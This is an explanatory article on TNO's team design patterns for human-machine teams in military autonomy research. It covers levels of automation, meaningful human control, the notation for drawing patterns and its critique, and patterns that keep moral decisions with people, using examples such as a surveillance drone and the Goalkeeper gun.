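# Team design patterns for human-machine teams in military autonomy research

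## What is a team design pattern, and where did the idea come from?

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how the members of a human-machine team share tasks, authority and information to solve a recurring problem. It is usually a simple diagram with a short structured text. Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, developed the method with colleagues abroad. Designers use it to compare ways of dividing work between people and machines that can act on their own. In defence, the main worry is whether people stay in control.

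Suppose an army unit sends a surveillance drone over empty terrain. The drone flies its route and photographs the ground by itself while an operator loosely monitors it. When people come into view, the operator takes over, because filming people affects their privacy and misjudging what they are doing could get someone shot. A pattern for this arrangement would name the two actors, show what each does before and after the people appear, and mark the handover. It would state that the arrangement is suitable when the drone can fly alone but isn't trusted to judge what people are doing. It would also describe the effects the designers expect, which are that the operator is free for other work most of the time but may have lost track of the scene when taking over. The pattern doesn't depend on the make of drone, so it could also serve for a ground robot that searches a building.

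*Meaningful Human Control* (Van Diggelen, 2019), a set of slides for a NATO seminar, includes a pattern for teleoperation, where a person steers the machine from a distance. Van Diggelen recommends it when the machine can do little by itself and skilled operators are available. The pattern provides a single, clear point of control but puts a heavy load on the operator. The example given is an unmanned aircraft.

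### Teams, supervision and levels of automation

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) use "human-machine team" to mean one or more people and one or more machines that work together for a longer period to achieve an objective. Much existing equipment does not meet this definition. They regard the armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as tools, because a remote operator commanded every action. Militaries want more autonomy than that because radio links fail indoors or under jamming, defence against hypersonic missiles is too fast for remote control, and a swarm of robots would need too many operators. People still prepare these more autonomous machines, give them orders and sometimes intervene during the mission, and the concept of a team covers all of these activities.

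The older account of such arrangements is supervisory control, in which a person allocates tasks to one or more machines and then monitors them. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) trace it to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 work on teleoperated underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank knew they could not build a fully autonomous robot for that environment, so they described a scale of automation with intermediate levels between fully manual and fully automatic operation.

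In the familiar ten-step version, the computer offers no assistance at level 1. At level 4 it suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters if the operator is distracted for a minute, because a level-6 machine goes ahead without approval, while a level-5 machine waits for it.

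### Meaningful human control

A level shows who has the authority, but not whether that person is able to use it. An operator with ten seconds to veto and no picture of the target has very little control. What this operator lacks is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Van Diggelen and colleagues recount that more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control, and they warn that the phrase has several possible interpretations.

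A NATO exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, tried to define meaningful human control. The team included TNO, NASA and defence or applied research bodies from the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. In the working definition that van Diggelen presented, people have meaningful human control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems" to enable a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, whether immediate or future. According to the team, this requires that the person be free to choose, be able to change what the system does, and have time to decide to engage, with sufficient understanding of both the situation and the system. The person must also be able to predict the system's behaviour and the effects of the environment.

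This definition is broad about both the means and the timing of control. Influence can come through policy, training, organisation or display design, and it can take effect after anything from seconds to days. An officer who sets the limits of the drone's search area the evening before is exercising control, provided she knows enough about the area and the machine. This is called prior control because it comes before the machine acts, while the operator who takes over in flight exercises real-time control.

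According to the same slides, opponents of autonomous weapons have asked for a stricter standard: people should control each individual attack as well as the overall operation, and only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. On a natural reading, a weapon that selects the moment of attack within limits set the day before could meet the NATO definition and fail the stricter one. The NATO definition also relies heavily on the word "sufficient", which it doesn't quantify. How much time an operator needs, and how much she has to know, depends on the task and on what the rest of the team is doing, so the definition cannot be applied without a description of the team.

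### Why a scale of levels was not enough

Johnson and colleagues explain why a level of automation is a poor description of a team. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers extended it to whole activities with many people and machines. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

Even the order of the levels is doubtful. A machine that only lists options ranks low, but if it filters the list and the person has no other way to learn the options, the filtering settles much of the decision. The word "autonomy" also covers both self-sufficiency (the capacity to do a job without help) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Johnson and colleagues discuss a version of level 6 in which the machine performs every part of the task, but only at the human's request. That machine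 is fully self-sufficient but has no self-directedness, so rating its autonomy "six out of ten" is close to meaningless.

The table also cannot easily show two parties acting at once, because it lists steps in sequence. In the original wording of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The human must therefore be watching while the machine works, yet the table contains no stop function.

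Some of this criticism applies more to the condensed list than to the 1978 original, which had separate columns for human and computer functions with arrows between them, and so already partly resembled a team diagram. Both versions are still open to the objection that automating one subtask changes what everybody else has to do, and the level does not show how.

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) turned this objection into a design method. Its central idea is interdependence, which they define as the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in a joint activity. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the activity cannot go ahead without them. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are soft, meaning the activity could proceed without them but goes better with them, such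 as a warning or a remark that somebody is running late. Based on their own work, Johnson and colleagues suspect that how teams handle soft dependencies separates great teams from good ones.

Their example of a blind person with a guide dog shows why dividing up the tasks is only a start. The person relies on the dog to navigate, and therefore also needs to control where the dog leads. This second need exists only while the person needs the dog. Similarly, handing the survey to the surveillance drone relieves the operator of a tedious job, but the operator must now know enough about the drone's position and what its camera has picked up to take over at short notice. A designer who only assigns each task to whichever party does it better will miss these added tasks.

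The method asks three things of both people and machines:

- Observability: each party's status, and what it knows about the task and surroundings, must be visible to the others. For the drone this might be a live map with its recent detections.
- Predictability: others must be able to rely on a party's actions when they plan their own. The operator should know what the drone will do if the radio link drops.
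- Directability: each party must be able to influence the others and be open to influence in turn, by a command or by something as slight as a warning.

Too much information can be as big a problem as too little. To find out how much a team needs, the designer breaks the work into subtasks and fills in a table of who could perform each one and who could support the performer. For example, if a robot recognises coffee mugs only some of the time and a person can help, the table shows that an interface between them is worth building.

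### From buildings to software to teams

The method yields an analysis of one task and one team. TNO later took its format for reusable descriptions from architecture. In *A Pattern Language* (1977), the architect Christopher Alexander and his co-authors described towns and buildings as collections of patterns, each pairing a recurring problem with the core of a solution that builders can carry out differently every time. *Sub-patterns for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Miller, 2016) gives the example of a room that should be sunny without overheating. An architect can put the windows on the sides away from the hottest sun, extend the eaves or hang blinds. The pattern includes the conflicting forces, here light and heat, so that a reader can judge which solution fits. Alexander also linked his patterns to one another, and hoped that stating forces and consequences openly would help people argue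 their case to the bodies that decide on building projects.

Software engineers took up the idea in the 1990s. *Design Patterns*, the catalogue that Erich Gamma and three colleagues published in 1995, named every pattern and described the problem it addresses, the solution, and its good and bad consequences. TNO's teleoperation entry likewise lists positive and negative effects.

In 2016 several groups applied the format to people working with autonomous machines, in chapters of the conference volume *Engineering Psychology and Cognitive Ergonomics*. One notation from that volume distinguishes Workers, who understand the objective and pursue it on their own initiative, from Tools, which act only on instruction. Every system needs a human Worker, but an intelligent software agent can take either role. As a Tool it receives delegated jobs, for instance when one operator tasks several unmanned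 aircraft. As a Worker it cooperates with the person like a pilot's assistant, but has no authority to set or question the objective. The notation's developers kept the levels of automation, treating the scale as an early collection of patterns that is valid for supervisory control.

An American project, IMPACT, supplied worked examples. It aimed to let a few people command several teams of unmanned vehicles with the help of a software task manager. In the "instructor and student" pattern, the software learns from the operator which events call for a new task. In "working agreements", the users decide beforehand how much authority the software has to assign tasks. "Ultimate override" lets the human take full control regardless of the agreement. The listed consequences of this last pattern are that a human has the final say where law or ethics requires a responsible person, but the team loses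 its shared understanding of how it works, and a person who can always override the machine may come to trust it too little.

Miller examined the problem side of patterns in more depth. He treated supervisory control as one large pattern, useful when somebody wants a goal achieved in a particular way without doing all the work, and looked for the forces that distinguish its variants. The main ones are the human's workload, how unpredictable the system is to the human, and the overall competence of the human and machine together. Delegating more reduces workload but makes the system less predictable, if competence stays the same. Better design can sometimes reduce both workload and unpredictability.

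Miller's test case was the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for the two pilots of an attack and scout helicopter. When they encountered an enemy, the system identified and displayed nearby places to take cover. The pilots could not interrupt this, because late advice could lead to the loss of the aircraft, but the system only made recommendations. It also drafted a report of the contact for higher command. This was less urgent, so the system normally waited for the pilots to review the draft. Before the mission, however, they could authorise it to send the report on its own when they were busy. The system therefore had two quite different relationships with the crew during the same encounter, which a single level of automation for the whole aircraft would have hidden. Miller concedes that his list of forces is incomplete and that its items overlap.

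### The TNO patterns

TNO's work on team design patterns starts with a chapter in the same conference volume, by Mark Neerincx, Jurriaan van Diggelen and Leo van Breda, on robot-assisted disaster response. According to TU Delft's *Team Design Patterns*, a wiki page on the method, their descriptions recorded whether each actor was a human, a software agent or a robot, whether the relationship was supervisory or collaborative, whether the actors shared a location, and the status of the pattern itself. A pattern was "proto" while under construction and "grounded" once it had, for example, passed an experiment.

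Their three examples covered adjustable working agreements between humans and agents, keeping an operator near the workstation when an event might call for immediate action, and managing many interactions at once. The chapter mixed two kinds of description that later work separates. A team design pattern describes the team's roles and coordination, while an interaction design pattern details how members communicate in a concrete situation, for example through an alert that calls the operator back to the screen.

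Three years later, van Diggelen, Neerincx and colleagues (2019) proposed a library of patterns in *Developing effective and resilient human-agent teamwork using team design patterns*. They reasoned that teams show behaviour that emerges from their members' interactions, so a designer cannot get a good team simply by perfecting each machine. Designers would choose desirable patterns from the library when building artificial team members. During operations, the artificial members would themselves use the patterns to help the team develop and to deal with problems as they arise. This second use is much more ambitious than anything in Alexander, whose patterns were for people to read. According to TU Delft's summary, the pattern language allowed for destructive as well as constructive patterns, and its examples came from spaceflight and railways, including a huddle for solving problems and a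 display that helps a team reflect after an action.

The diagrams reached their present form in "Team Design Patterns", a conference paper that van Diggelen published later in 2019 with Matthew Johnson, the lead author of the coactive design work. *Teaming up with information agents* (van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht, 2021) explains that the new graphical language distinguishes work that directly advances the task from indirect work such as monitoring, and can nest one arrangement inside another over time. In a pattern with manual and autonomous phases, the handover is a separate phase. Even during the highly autonomous phase, the person devotes a small part of their attention to monitoring, in preparation for taking the task back. For the drone operator, the success of the takeover may depend on that attention, which a scale of levels cannot represent.

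The link with coactive design continued. Schraagen and his colleagues, for instance, used design patterns to provide observability, predictability and directability in several teams of humans and semi-autonomous agents. But the method has spread slowly. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command and control, still called it an emerging approach.

In his NATO slides of June 2019, van Diggelen said the patterns should be simple enough for everyone involved in a project to discuss, general enough to cover a broad range of teamwork, descriptive enough to allow comparison between solutions, and structured enough to lead from an intuitive picture to a formal specification. These requirements are in tension, especially simplicity and structure. The stated goal was a library of patterns for meaningful human control.

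## How is a pattern drawn and written down?

Each pattern has a drawing, made with a small set of symbols that van Diggelen and Johnson introduced in 2019, and a text that follows a template. In *Human and AI*, a talk to Dutch human-factors specialists, van Diggelen (2019) said the language focuses on nesting and time.

### The symbols

A student project page at TU Delft explains the symbols. There are two kinds of actor, human and robot, each drawn as a small figure that has a head and can hold an object. A coloured-in object means the actor is doing physical work, or handling tangible things, while a coloured-in head means it is doing cognitive work, such as reading a map or choosing a route.

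The colour shows how the work relates to the team's goal. Dark red stands for direct work, which brings the team closer to the goal. Pale red stands for indirect work, usually monitoring, which makes the team more effective or efficient without bringing it closer to the goal. Dark grey stands for off-task work. In a drone survey, photographing the next field is direct work, monitoring the drone is indirect, and filling in a leave form is off-task. The designer can also fill only part of a head or an object to show how much of the actor's capacity the work takes up.

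Lines between the figures show communication. A dotted line is an open channel. A dotted line with an arrow means supervision, and the arrow shows who supervises whom. If there is no line, the actors do not communicate.

A single missing line in a drawing can represent several problems, as it does for the autonomous mode of an experimental intelligence analysis tool built by Van Diggelen and colleagues. The tool's software agents help a user work out, for example, why an unknown drone was flying near a military site. In autonomous mode, the agents collect and process the information without human intervention, so the user cannot correct their mistakes, keep them away from sensitive sources, or point them towards a promising lead.

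In joint work, two actors contribute to the same task. A designer can draw this as two figures with dark red heads and an open line between them. The intelligence tool has a collaborative mode of this kind, in which the agents quickly process large amounts of data and the user contributes common sense and knowledge of the field.

### From manual work to phased autonomy

The simplest drawing, a single human figure with a dark red head, represents manual work. In the drawing for supervisory control, a robot does the task and has the dark red head. The human's head is pale red because the person's work is now indirect, and an arrow runs from the human to the robot.

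Teleoperation lies between the two. Van Diggelen's talk includes a written specification of it that gives numbers for the partly filled heads. In the task of teleoperating, the human has a "level of engagement" of 1.0 and the machine has 0.1. The machine also has an engagement of 1.0 in a second task, carrying out the instructions. The specification classes the first task as direct cognitive work and the second as direct physical work. The slides don't define the scale, so it is probably safest to read 0.1 as "a little". The machine's two values add up to 1.1, so they can't be fractions of its total engagement.

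Phased autonomy puts manual work and autonomous work one after the other inside a larger frame. In the version van Diggelen and colleagues describe, the person first does the task manually and then chooses to hand it to the machine.

The handover needs a phase of its own because the person must know different things before and after it. Someone who has been glancing at a screen knows much less about where the vehicle is, what is around it and what it was about to do than someone who has been steering for ten minutes. A drawing that went straight from one mode to the other would imply that the person gains this knowledge instantly. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car on a motorway, which should not unexpectedly hand full control to the driver in difficult traffic. The driver would have neither the time nor the awareness to intervene, and might still be blamed.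 Giving the handover its own frame makes the designer decide what the car and the driver each do during it. For example, the car might slow down, show the driver what it has detected, and keep steering until the driver confirms.

For the same reason, the supervisor's head is never drawn quite empty in the autonomous phase. Without some monitoring, the supervisor would begin the handover knowing nothing about the situation. Monitoring takes attention, which is easy to forget when one operator is meant to run many machines. If each drone took a tenth of an operator's attention, ten drones would use up all of it, and the operator could not take over any of them without neglecting the rest. Attention surely doesn't divide that neatly, but a designer who draws the figures will at least notice the problem.

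### The written template

The drawing shows an arrangement, and the text describes when it is suitable and what its disadvantages are. *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming* (Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx, 2021) provides a full example from a project on software that helps firefighters deal with hazardous substances. The software uses weather services, chemical sensors and firefighters' reports to show the current gas cloud and predict its spread.

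They designed three patterns that give the software more and more responsibility. An Informing Agent keeps the firefighters up to date. An Advising Agent also recommends actions, and a Deciding Agent can choose actions and carry them out independently. The entry for the Advising Agent runs roughly as follows:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Advising Agent |
| Description | Person and agent both monitor the environment, and the person also works on the mission. When something changes, the agent recalculates its model, recommends an action, explains it and monitors the person's response. The person accepts or declines. |
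| Structure | The drawing |
| Example | New gas measurements change the predicted cloud. The agent displays the new cloud and recommends places for further measurements. |
| Requirements | The person understands well enough what is happening. The agent understands what the change implies and can suggest actions. The agent can explain what changed and why it gives this advice. People have enough trust in its ability to advise. |
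| Advantages | The person gets active support in deciding. The agent has to understand only the change that prompted the advice, and not the implications of the action it proposes. |
| Disadvantages | Constant suggestions might annoy the person. Badly calibrated advice might confuse or distract. The agent can give only advice that its designers prepared. |

The requirements apply to the people as well as the software, which is unusual in a technical specification. The first applies to the firefighter, the next two apply to the agent, and the one about trust concerns the relation between them. None has a threshold, so a test team would still have to decide how much understanding or trust is enough.

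The second advantage looks to me like a mixed blessing, if the template's readers will be commanders.

Such an agent is easier to build, but the firefighter alone must then think about what will happen to the crew that drives to the new measuring point. The advantage therefore makes the first requirement harder to meet, and the table doesn't show this connection.

In *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues (2023) describe a very similar arrangement called "AI Advisor and Human Performer". Their template has a description in numbered steps, a visualisation, the expected effect, and a "use when" field, which Beuker and colleagues' template lacks. Here that field gives a precise and rather narrow condition, that the person lacks the experience to think of a wide range of options but has enough to choose the best one from a list. But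 all the expected effects listed for this pattern are benefits, so a designer relying on this version would get no warning about annoying or distracting advice. Van Diggelen's teleoperation entry has both a "use when" field and a negative effect, which seems the better model.

### Organisation, team and interaction patterns

The template works for a team, but some design questions are larger than a team and others are smaller.

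An organisation pattern describes how roles and responsibilities around the team fit together, for example who trains the operators, who maintains the software and who sets the rules for its use. Van Diggelen's talk uses radiology to show why this matters. Software may take over interpreting some images and help plan treatment, but it also creates new work, such as retraining the system, which requires new skills. A drawing of one radiologist and one program reading a scan would leave that work out. In the military, a commander plans the mission, an officer briefs the soldiers and the soldiers carry it out, so much of the control over a machine may lie outside the team that operates it.

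Interaction patterns sit below the team pattern and settle the details of communication. Beuker and colleagues turned each of their three team patterns into interaction patterns for the same decision, whether to alert the public to a gas cloud. In every version, the screen showed the firefighter which vulnerable locations the cloud was likely to reach. The other support on the screen depended on whether the agent's role was to inform, advise or decide. One team pattern can lead to many screens, and a bad screen can undermine a sensible division of work, for instance by putting the recommendation in a menu that nobody opens.

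Patterns also vary in how abstract they are. At the workshop where van Zoelen and colleagues developed their patterns, groups of about six people worked on cases ranging from burning factories to wildlife monitoring, and produced team patterns at quite different levels of detail. Some specified the technology, such as computer vision with a stereo camera. The organisers later harmonised the patterns and kept those that fitted at least one case besides the original. This made the patterns easier to reuse, but someone reading a pattern that omits the camera won't learn from it that the camera works badly in smoke.

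### Drawing the surveillance drone

The drone from the previous section, which surveys empty terrain and hands over to its operator when people appear, needs about five frames:

1. Launch. The operator flies the drone by hand. Her head is fully dark red. The drone's head has a sliver of dark red, and the object it holds is fully dark red because it carries out her commands. An arrow runs from her to the drone.
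2. Handover to the drone. She checks the route and the limits of the search area, and the drone reports that it is ready. Both heads are partly pale red. Someone still has to keep the drone in the air, so some dark red remains.
3. Survey. The drone's head and object are dark red. The operator's head has a thin slice of pale red for monitoring, and the rest is dark grey if she turns to unrelated work.
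4. Handover to the operator. People have come into view. The drone keeps flying and sends her its position and recent images, while pale red fills more of her head as she works out what is going on.
5. Judgement. Her head is dark red, because she now decides what the people are doing and whether to go on filming them. The drone holds its position.

An outer frame around all five frames marks them as phases of one pattern. The drawing is a good basis for a conversation because even an officer who has never seen the notation could ask why the operator is allowed to do unrelated work in frame 3, or whether she has enough information in frame 4.

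But an engineer could not build the drone from this drawing, because it doesn't say what triggers frame 4. "People come into view" could mean one uncertain detection or several seconds of clear video, and either the drone or the operator might notice them. In Van Zoelen and colleagues' pattern "AI Performer and Human Assistant", the machine monitors its own state and asks for help when it needs it. In their example, a ground robot in a burning factory finds a victim and determines whether it can handle the situation alone. If the drone works this way and its software fails to recognise a person lying under a tree, the handover never starts. An operator who is also watching might catch the mistake, but could easily miss it when paying the drone little attention.

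The frames also have an order but no durations. Frame 4 might last five seconds or two minutes, and the operator's chance of understanding the scene depends heavily on how long it lasts. The dotted line shows that she and the drone can communicate, but not what the drone tells her or what happens if someone jams the radio.

The most serious problem is that frame 5 follows frame 4 as if the operator always responded. If she is away from her desk, the drone could keep filming, hover, or fly home. Even if it hovers, it may go on filming the people whose privacy was the reason for the handover. Written patterns have the same gap. In the Advising Agent pattern, the person can only accept or decline. The students at TU Delft designed a pattern in which the robot Pepper reminds a patient to take medicine. Pepper plays music to get attention, asks whether the patient has already taken the medicine,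 gives the reminder if not, waits for confirmation and then congratulates the patient. The students noted that the waiting time should depend on the task, but their list of steps has no branch for a patient who never confirms.

A designer can fill these gaps in the text or in an interaction pattern. One sentence might be enough, such as "If the operator doesn't confirm within twenty seconds, the drone turns its camera away, moves off and repeats the alert." Van Diggelen and colleagues say that a design should address the conditions and procedures for transferring a task. But the picture looks complete without these details, so people may agree on the drawing while each imagines a different deadline.

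### The 2023 critique of the notation

Fleiner, Zvekan and Hatas (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of the Visual Notation for Team Design Patterns*, examined the symbols themselves. Their three-page paper appeared at the same conference series where van Diggelen and Johnson had introduced the language four years earlier. Fleiner was no hostile outsider, having worked on the patterns of van Zoelen and colleagues. The paper covers the original notation and its "visual dialects", the variants that later authors drew, and it looks at four properties:

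- Concrete syntax: the visible symbols and the rules for combining them.
- Semiotic clarity: whether each concept has exactly one symbol and each symbol exactly one meaning.
- Semantic transparency: whether a newcomer can guess what a symbol means from its appearance.
- Diagrammatic complexity: how much a reader has to take in at once.

Fleiner and colleagues call the notation powerful, but conclude that it still has shortcomings that might hinder its worldwide adoption.

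The symbols described above could cause problems under the same four criteria. Semiotic clarity suffers most because the notation has dialects. The TU Delft page uses pale red for indirect work, whereas van Diggelen and colleagues describe a dotted fill in their paper on information agents. In their 2023 chapter on military teams, humans are round figures and machines are angular ones, blue blocks stand for ordinary tasks, and red blocks with an exclamation mark stand for moral tasks. Red means "direct work" in one drawing and "moral decision" in another. Confusing the two is dangerous for a military reader, since plenty of direct work, such as flying from one field to the next, has no moral weight.

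The original language also has some overlap, because it shows supervision both as an arrow between the actors and as pale red in the supervisor's head. This may be deliberate, since the arrow shows the relationship and the colour shows the effort. But designers then need a rule for an arrow without any pale red, which could mean that the supervisor has stopped paying attention or that somebody forgot to colour in the head. Designers must also judge where direct work ends and indirect work begins. One might colour the route check in frame 2 dark red because the survey cannot start without a route, while another might colour it pale red as preparation.

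The notation is only partly transparent. A newcomer will probably recognise the human and the robot, and may guess that a filled head means thinking, but could not guess that pale red means indirect work. A facilitator can explain the short legend in a few minutes, so this fault matters less in a workshop than in a library that people are meant to use on their own.

Patterns become complex quickly as teams grow. A team of *n* actors has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible lines between pairs, so two actors have one and six have fifteen. Each line can be open, absent or supervisory, and can change from one phase to the next. Nesting helps by hiding detail inside a larger frame, but the reader then has to look in several places to find out who is watching the drone.

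How much these faults matter depends on whether readers misunderstand the drawings, which only an experiment could settle. Nobody seems to have revised the symbols since the critique. *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (2025), which its authors summarise on the site Modeling Languages, instead extends BPMN, a widely used notation for business processes, to cover work that people share with AI agents. BPMN has standard symbols for timers and alternative paths, so it could show what the drone does after twenty seconds of silence. But it has no standard way to show that the operator was giving the drone only a tenth of her attention before the silence began.

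## How do the patterns keep moral decisions with people?

A pattern can show who does a task without settling who should do it. In their 2023 chapter on military teams, van Diggelen and colleagues add the rule that people make all the moral decisions. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, and it may do other work by itself, such as finding its way across a field.

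They define a moral decision broadly, as any decision that affects human values, and the values they list include privacy, freedom and comradeship as well as physical safety. The effect can be indirect. For example, when software sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, someone further down the chain may fire because of its labels. Decisions to hold back or to pass the matter to someone else also count.

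Taken literally, the definition covers much of what a surveillance drone does. A drone that drops to twenty metres above a back garden affects the privacy of whoever is sitting there, even though it is only moving, and van Diggelen and colleagues give locomotion as an example of work that isn't morally sensitive. In an earlier and more practical paper from the same group, *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) call a situation morally sensitive only if its moral side is important enough to justify more careful deliberation. This makes the need for a threshold explicit, but designers still have to set it.

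### The ten patterns of 2023

The chapter applies the rule in ten patterns, which show moral tasks in red and other tasks in blue. The human figures have a heart, which stands for emotion and intuition, and ordinary machines don't. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that these machines can't perform moral tasks as people do, because they lack the evolutionary background and can't appreciate a decision's emotional impact.

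| Group | Pattern | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 1 | A machine performs a non-moral task. |
| | 2 | A person performs a moral task. |
| Joint work | 3 | A person and a machine perform a moral task together. |
| Monitoring and takeover | 4 | A person checks that the machine stays out of moral tasks. |
| | 5 | As in 4, and the person takes over when a moral issue comes up. |
| Limits set beforehand | 6 | A person does the moral part in advance, and the machine does the rest during the operation. |
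| | 7 | As in 6, but several people set the limits. |
| | 8 | As in 6, but a person also keeps control until the decision takes effect. |
| Machines with a moral model | 9 | The machine performs the moral task. |
| | 10 | The machine recognises a moral issue and leaves the decision to a person. |

In pattern 3, the machine supports the decision, for example by comparing courses of action or estimating the collateral damage of an attack, and the person decides. This appears to conflict with the rule, which according to van Diggelen and colleagues also "precludes any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome", because an estimate that had no influence on the outcome would be useless. They presumably mean influence that bypasses the person, but an officer who can't check the estimate may end up approving whichever option it makes look best. To address this, they propose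 that the machine explain its advice, so that people neither follow it blindly nor ignore it.

Van Diggelen and colleagues use a surveillance drone to illustrate both human takeover and limits set in advance. In pattern 5, the operator takes over when civilians appear, weighs a thorough inspection against their privacy, and either keeps the drone low or sends it higher. In pattern 6, she makes that choice before launch by forbidding the drone to fly low over civilians. Nobody has to watch during the flight, and a lost radio link matters much less, but she has to foresee the situations the drone will encounter.

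Pattern 7 exists because military planning rarely rests with one person. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the process leading to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war. People make moral decisions at many of these stages, each with the information available at their level, and afterwards it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible.

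Pattern 8 lets a person consider the actual circumstances until the last moment. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest it may also help prevent "sniper's syndrome", the emotional suffering of drone pilots who kill from a great distance. They don't explain how, and having the final say could just as easily make the experience worse.

The researchers acknowledge that the patterns support human control but don't guarantee it. The team or the wider organisation still has to make sure, for instance, that a takeover doesn't surprise the operator.

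### The four patterns of 2020

Van der Waa and colleagues had divided up the moral work itself. One part is moral supervision, which means noticing that a situation is morally sensitive. Others are explaining the moral context to a teammate and making the decision. There is also value elicitation, in which people make their values explicit and transfer them to a machine. The four patterns give the machine more and more of this work:

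- Human moral decision maker: the person supervises both the task and its moral side, and takes over when a moral decision comes up.
- Supported moral decision-making: the person watches only for moral issues, and the machine explains the situation when she interrupts it. For example, a surgeon steps in to treat a complication, and the surgical robot points out that the treatment could reduce the patient's quality of life in a way the patient had said he didn't want.
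- Coactive moral decision-making: the person is on standby and may be doing something else. The machine notices the issue, calls her, explains it and helps her decide.
- Autonomous moral decision-making: people hand over their values, and the machine does everything else. Van der Waa and colleagues list this as impossible with the technology of the time.

Three of these closely resemble patterns 5, 10 and 9 in the 2023 set. The main addition in 2023 is the group of patterns in which people set limits beforehand. In the 2020 set, the only moral work people did in advance was to give the machine their full set of values, and no pattern covered a plain instruction such as "don't fly low over civilians". This was a serious gap, because such an instruction needs neither a constant supervisor nor a machine with a theory of ethics.

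But the newer set also lost some detail. Each 2020 pattern has a table of requirements, advantages and disadvantages, while most of the 2023 patterns have only a drawing and a paragraph. The 2020 drawings also use a dashed arrow to show who starts a switch from one arrangement to another. In the 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues describe only a thick grey arrow for the order of events, so the text has to explain who starts the switch.

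### Restricting autonomy to one context

All of these patterns divide work within a team. A commander can also restrict where a machine may act autonomously. Van Diggelen and colleagues use the moral operational design domain for this. They define it as the set of conditions in which a system, given its design, will operate in a morally acceptable way.

The term comes from Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control: actionable properties for AI system development*. Car makers already specify an operational design domain, which covers conditions such as the types of road and weather in which an automated driving system can function. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this idea to include where a system ought to function. For example, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but its acceptable use is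 driving nails.

The military example is Goalkeeper, a radar-guided gun that defends a warship against missiles at close range. According to Shephard Media's *Thales wins Netherlands Goalkeeper modification contract*, it automatically detects and tracks targets, opens fire and assesses whether it has destroyed them. Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* gives a reported time of 5.5 seconds between detecting a missile flying at twice the speed of sound and destroying it. If that figure is roughly right, nobody could usefully approve each shot. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that crews use the autonomous mode only against fast incoming missiles in open waters, where the targets are clearly identifiable and falling debris does less harm.

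The type of target matters here as much as the open water. Military Periscope notes that the gun can also engage aircraft and fast surface vessels. A missile flying low towards a frigate is hard to mistake for something harmless, but a speedboat might carry attackers, smugglers or somebody who is lost. Autonomous fire at boats would therefore fall outside the domain, even with the same gun in the same waters. The domain is also specific to one weapon design. Janes (2023) reported that the Dutch government would replace the gun with a missile system on two frigates, and someone would have to work out new acceptable conditions for that system.

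For some systems the domain is empty, which amounts to a ban. Van Diggelen and colleagues think a ban is right for machines that can do great harm and are too unpredictable to control. They oppose banning every autonomous weapon that lacks meaningful human control, partly because such control depends on the people and the setting as well as the weapon, so an inspector can't detect its absence as he could detect a forbidden chemical. They also ask whether it is moral to send soldiers into the line of fire because a robot failed to meet the requirement for meaningful human control under all possible conditions. They suggest allowing armed land robots on open battlefields but banning them in towns.

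This policy is sensible, but somebody has to notice when the conditions no longer hold. A geofence can keep a robot out of a town, but it can't detect refugees who have walked onto the battlefield. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, because people disagree about them and the relevant considerations are hard to quantify. They want people to decide whether a system may go outside its domain, which in practice means someone must still monitor it.

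### A torpedo, a mine and an unmanned vessel

The rule depends on the difference between making a moral decision and carrying one out. Van Diggelen and colleagues test it on three naval weapons.

A guided torpedo probably doesn't make a moral decision when it hits its target, because people made that decision when they launched it. An intelligent mine is less clear. People program it to explode when it recognises a certain acoustic signature, but a ship with that signature may arrive long afterwards. The third example is an unmanned surface vessel that neutralises a contact it has classified as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues place the three on a spectrum and concede that they can't clearly define the line between carrying out a decision and making one. Experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom to interpret its orders.

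The drawings don't help much with that judgement. All three weapons could be drawn as pattern 6, with a person doing the moral part beforehand and the machine doing the rest. The experts still have to decide whether the vessel's share of the work should be a blue block or a red one, because the colour only shows what the designer thought.

A useful test might be whether two competent officers with all the facts could still disagree about a contact. They would have little reason to disagree about whether a sound matches a stored signature, but they could easily disagree about whether an unlit boat heading for a frigate is a threat, because that depends on what its crew intends and how much risk the frigate should accept. By this test, the mine carries out a decision, though perhaps a reckless one, while the vessel makes one. The test wouldn't settle every case, but it casts some doubt on the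 chapter's example of prior control, since a drone ordered not to fly low over civilians has to work out who is a civilian. An order not to fly low over *people* would be safer, because the drone would only have to recognize people.

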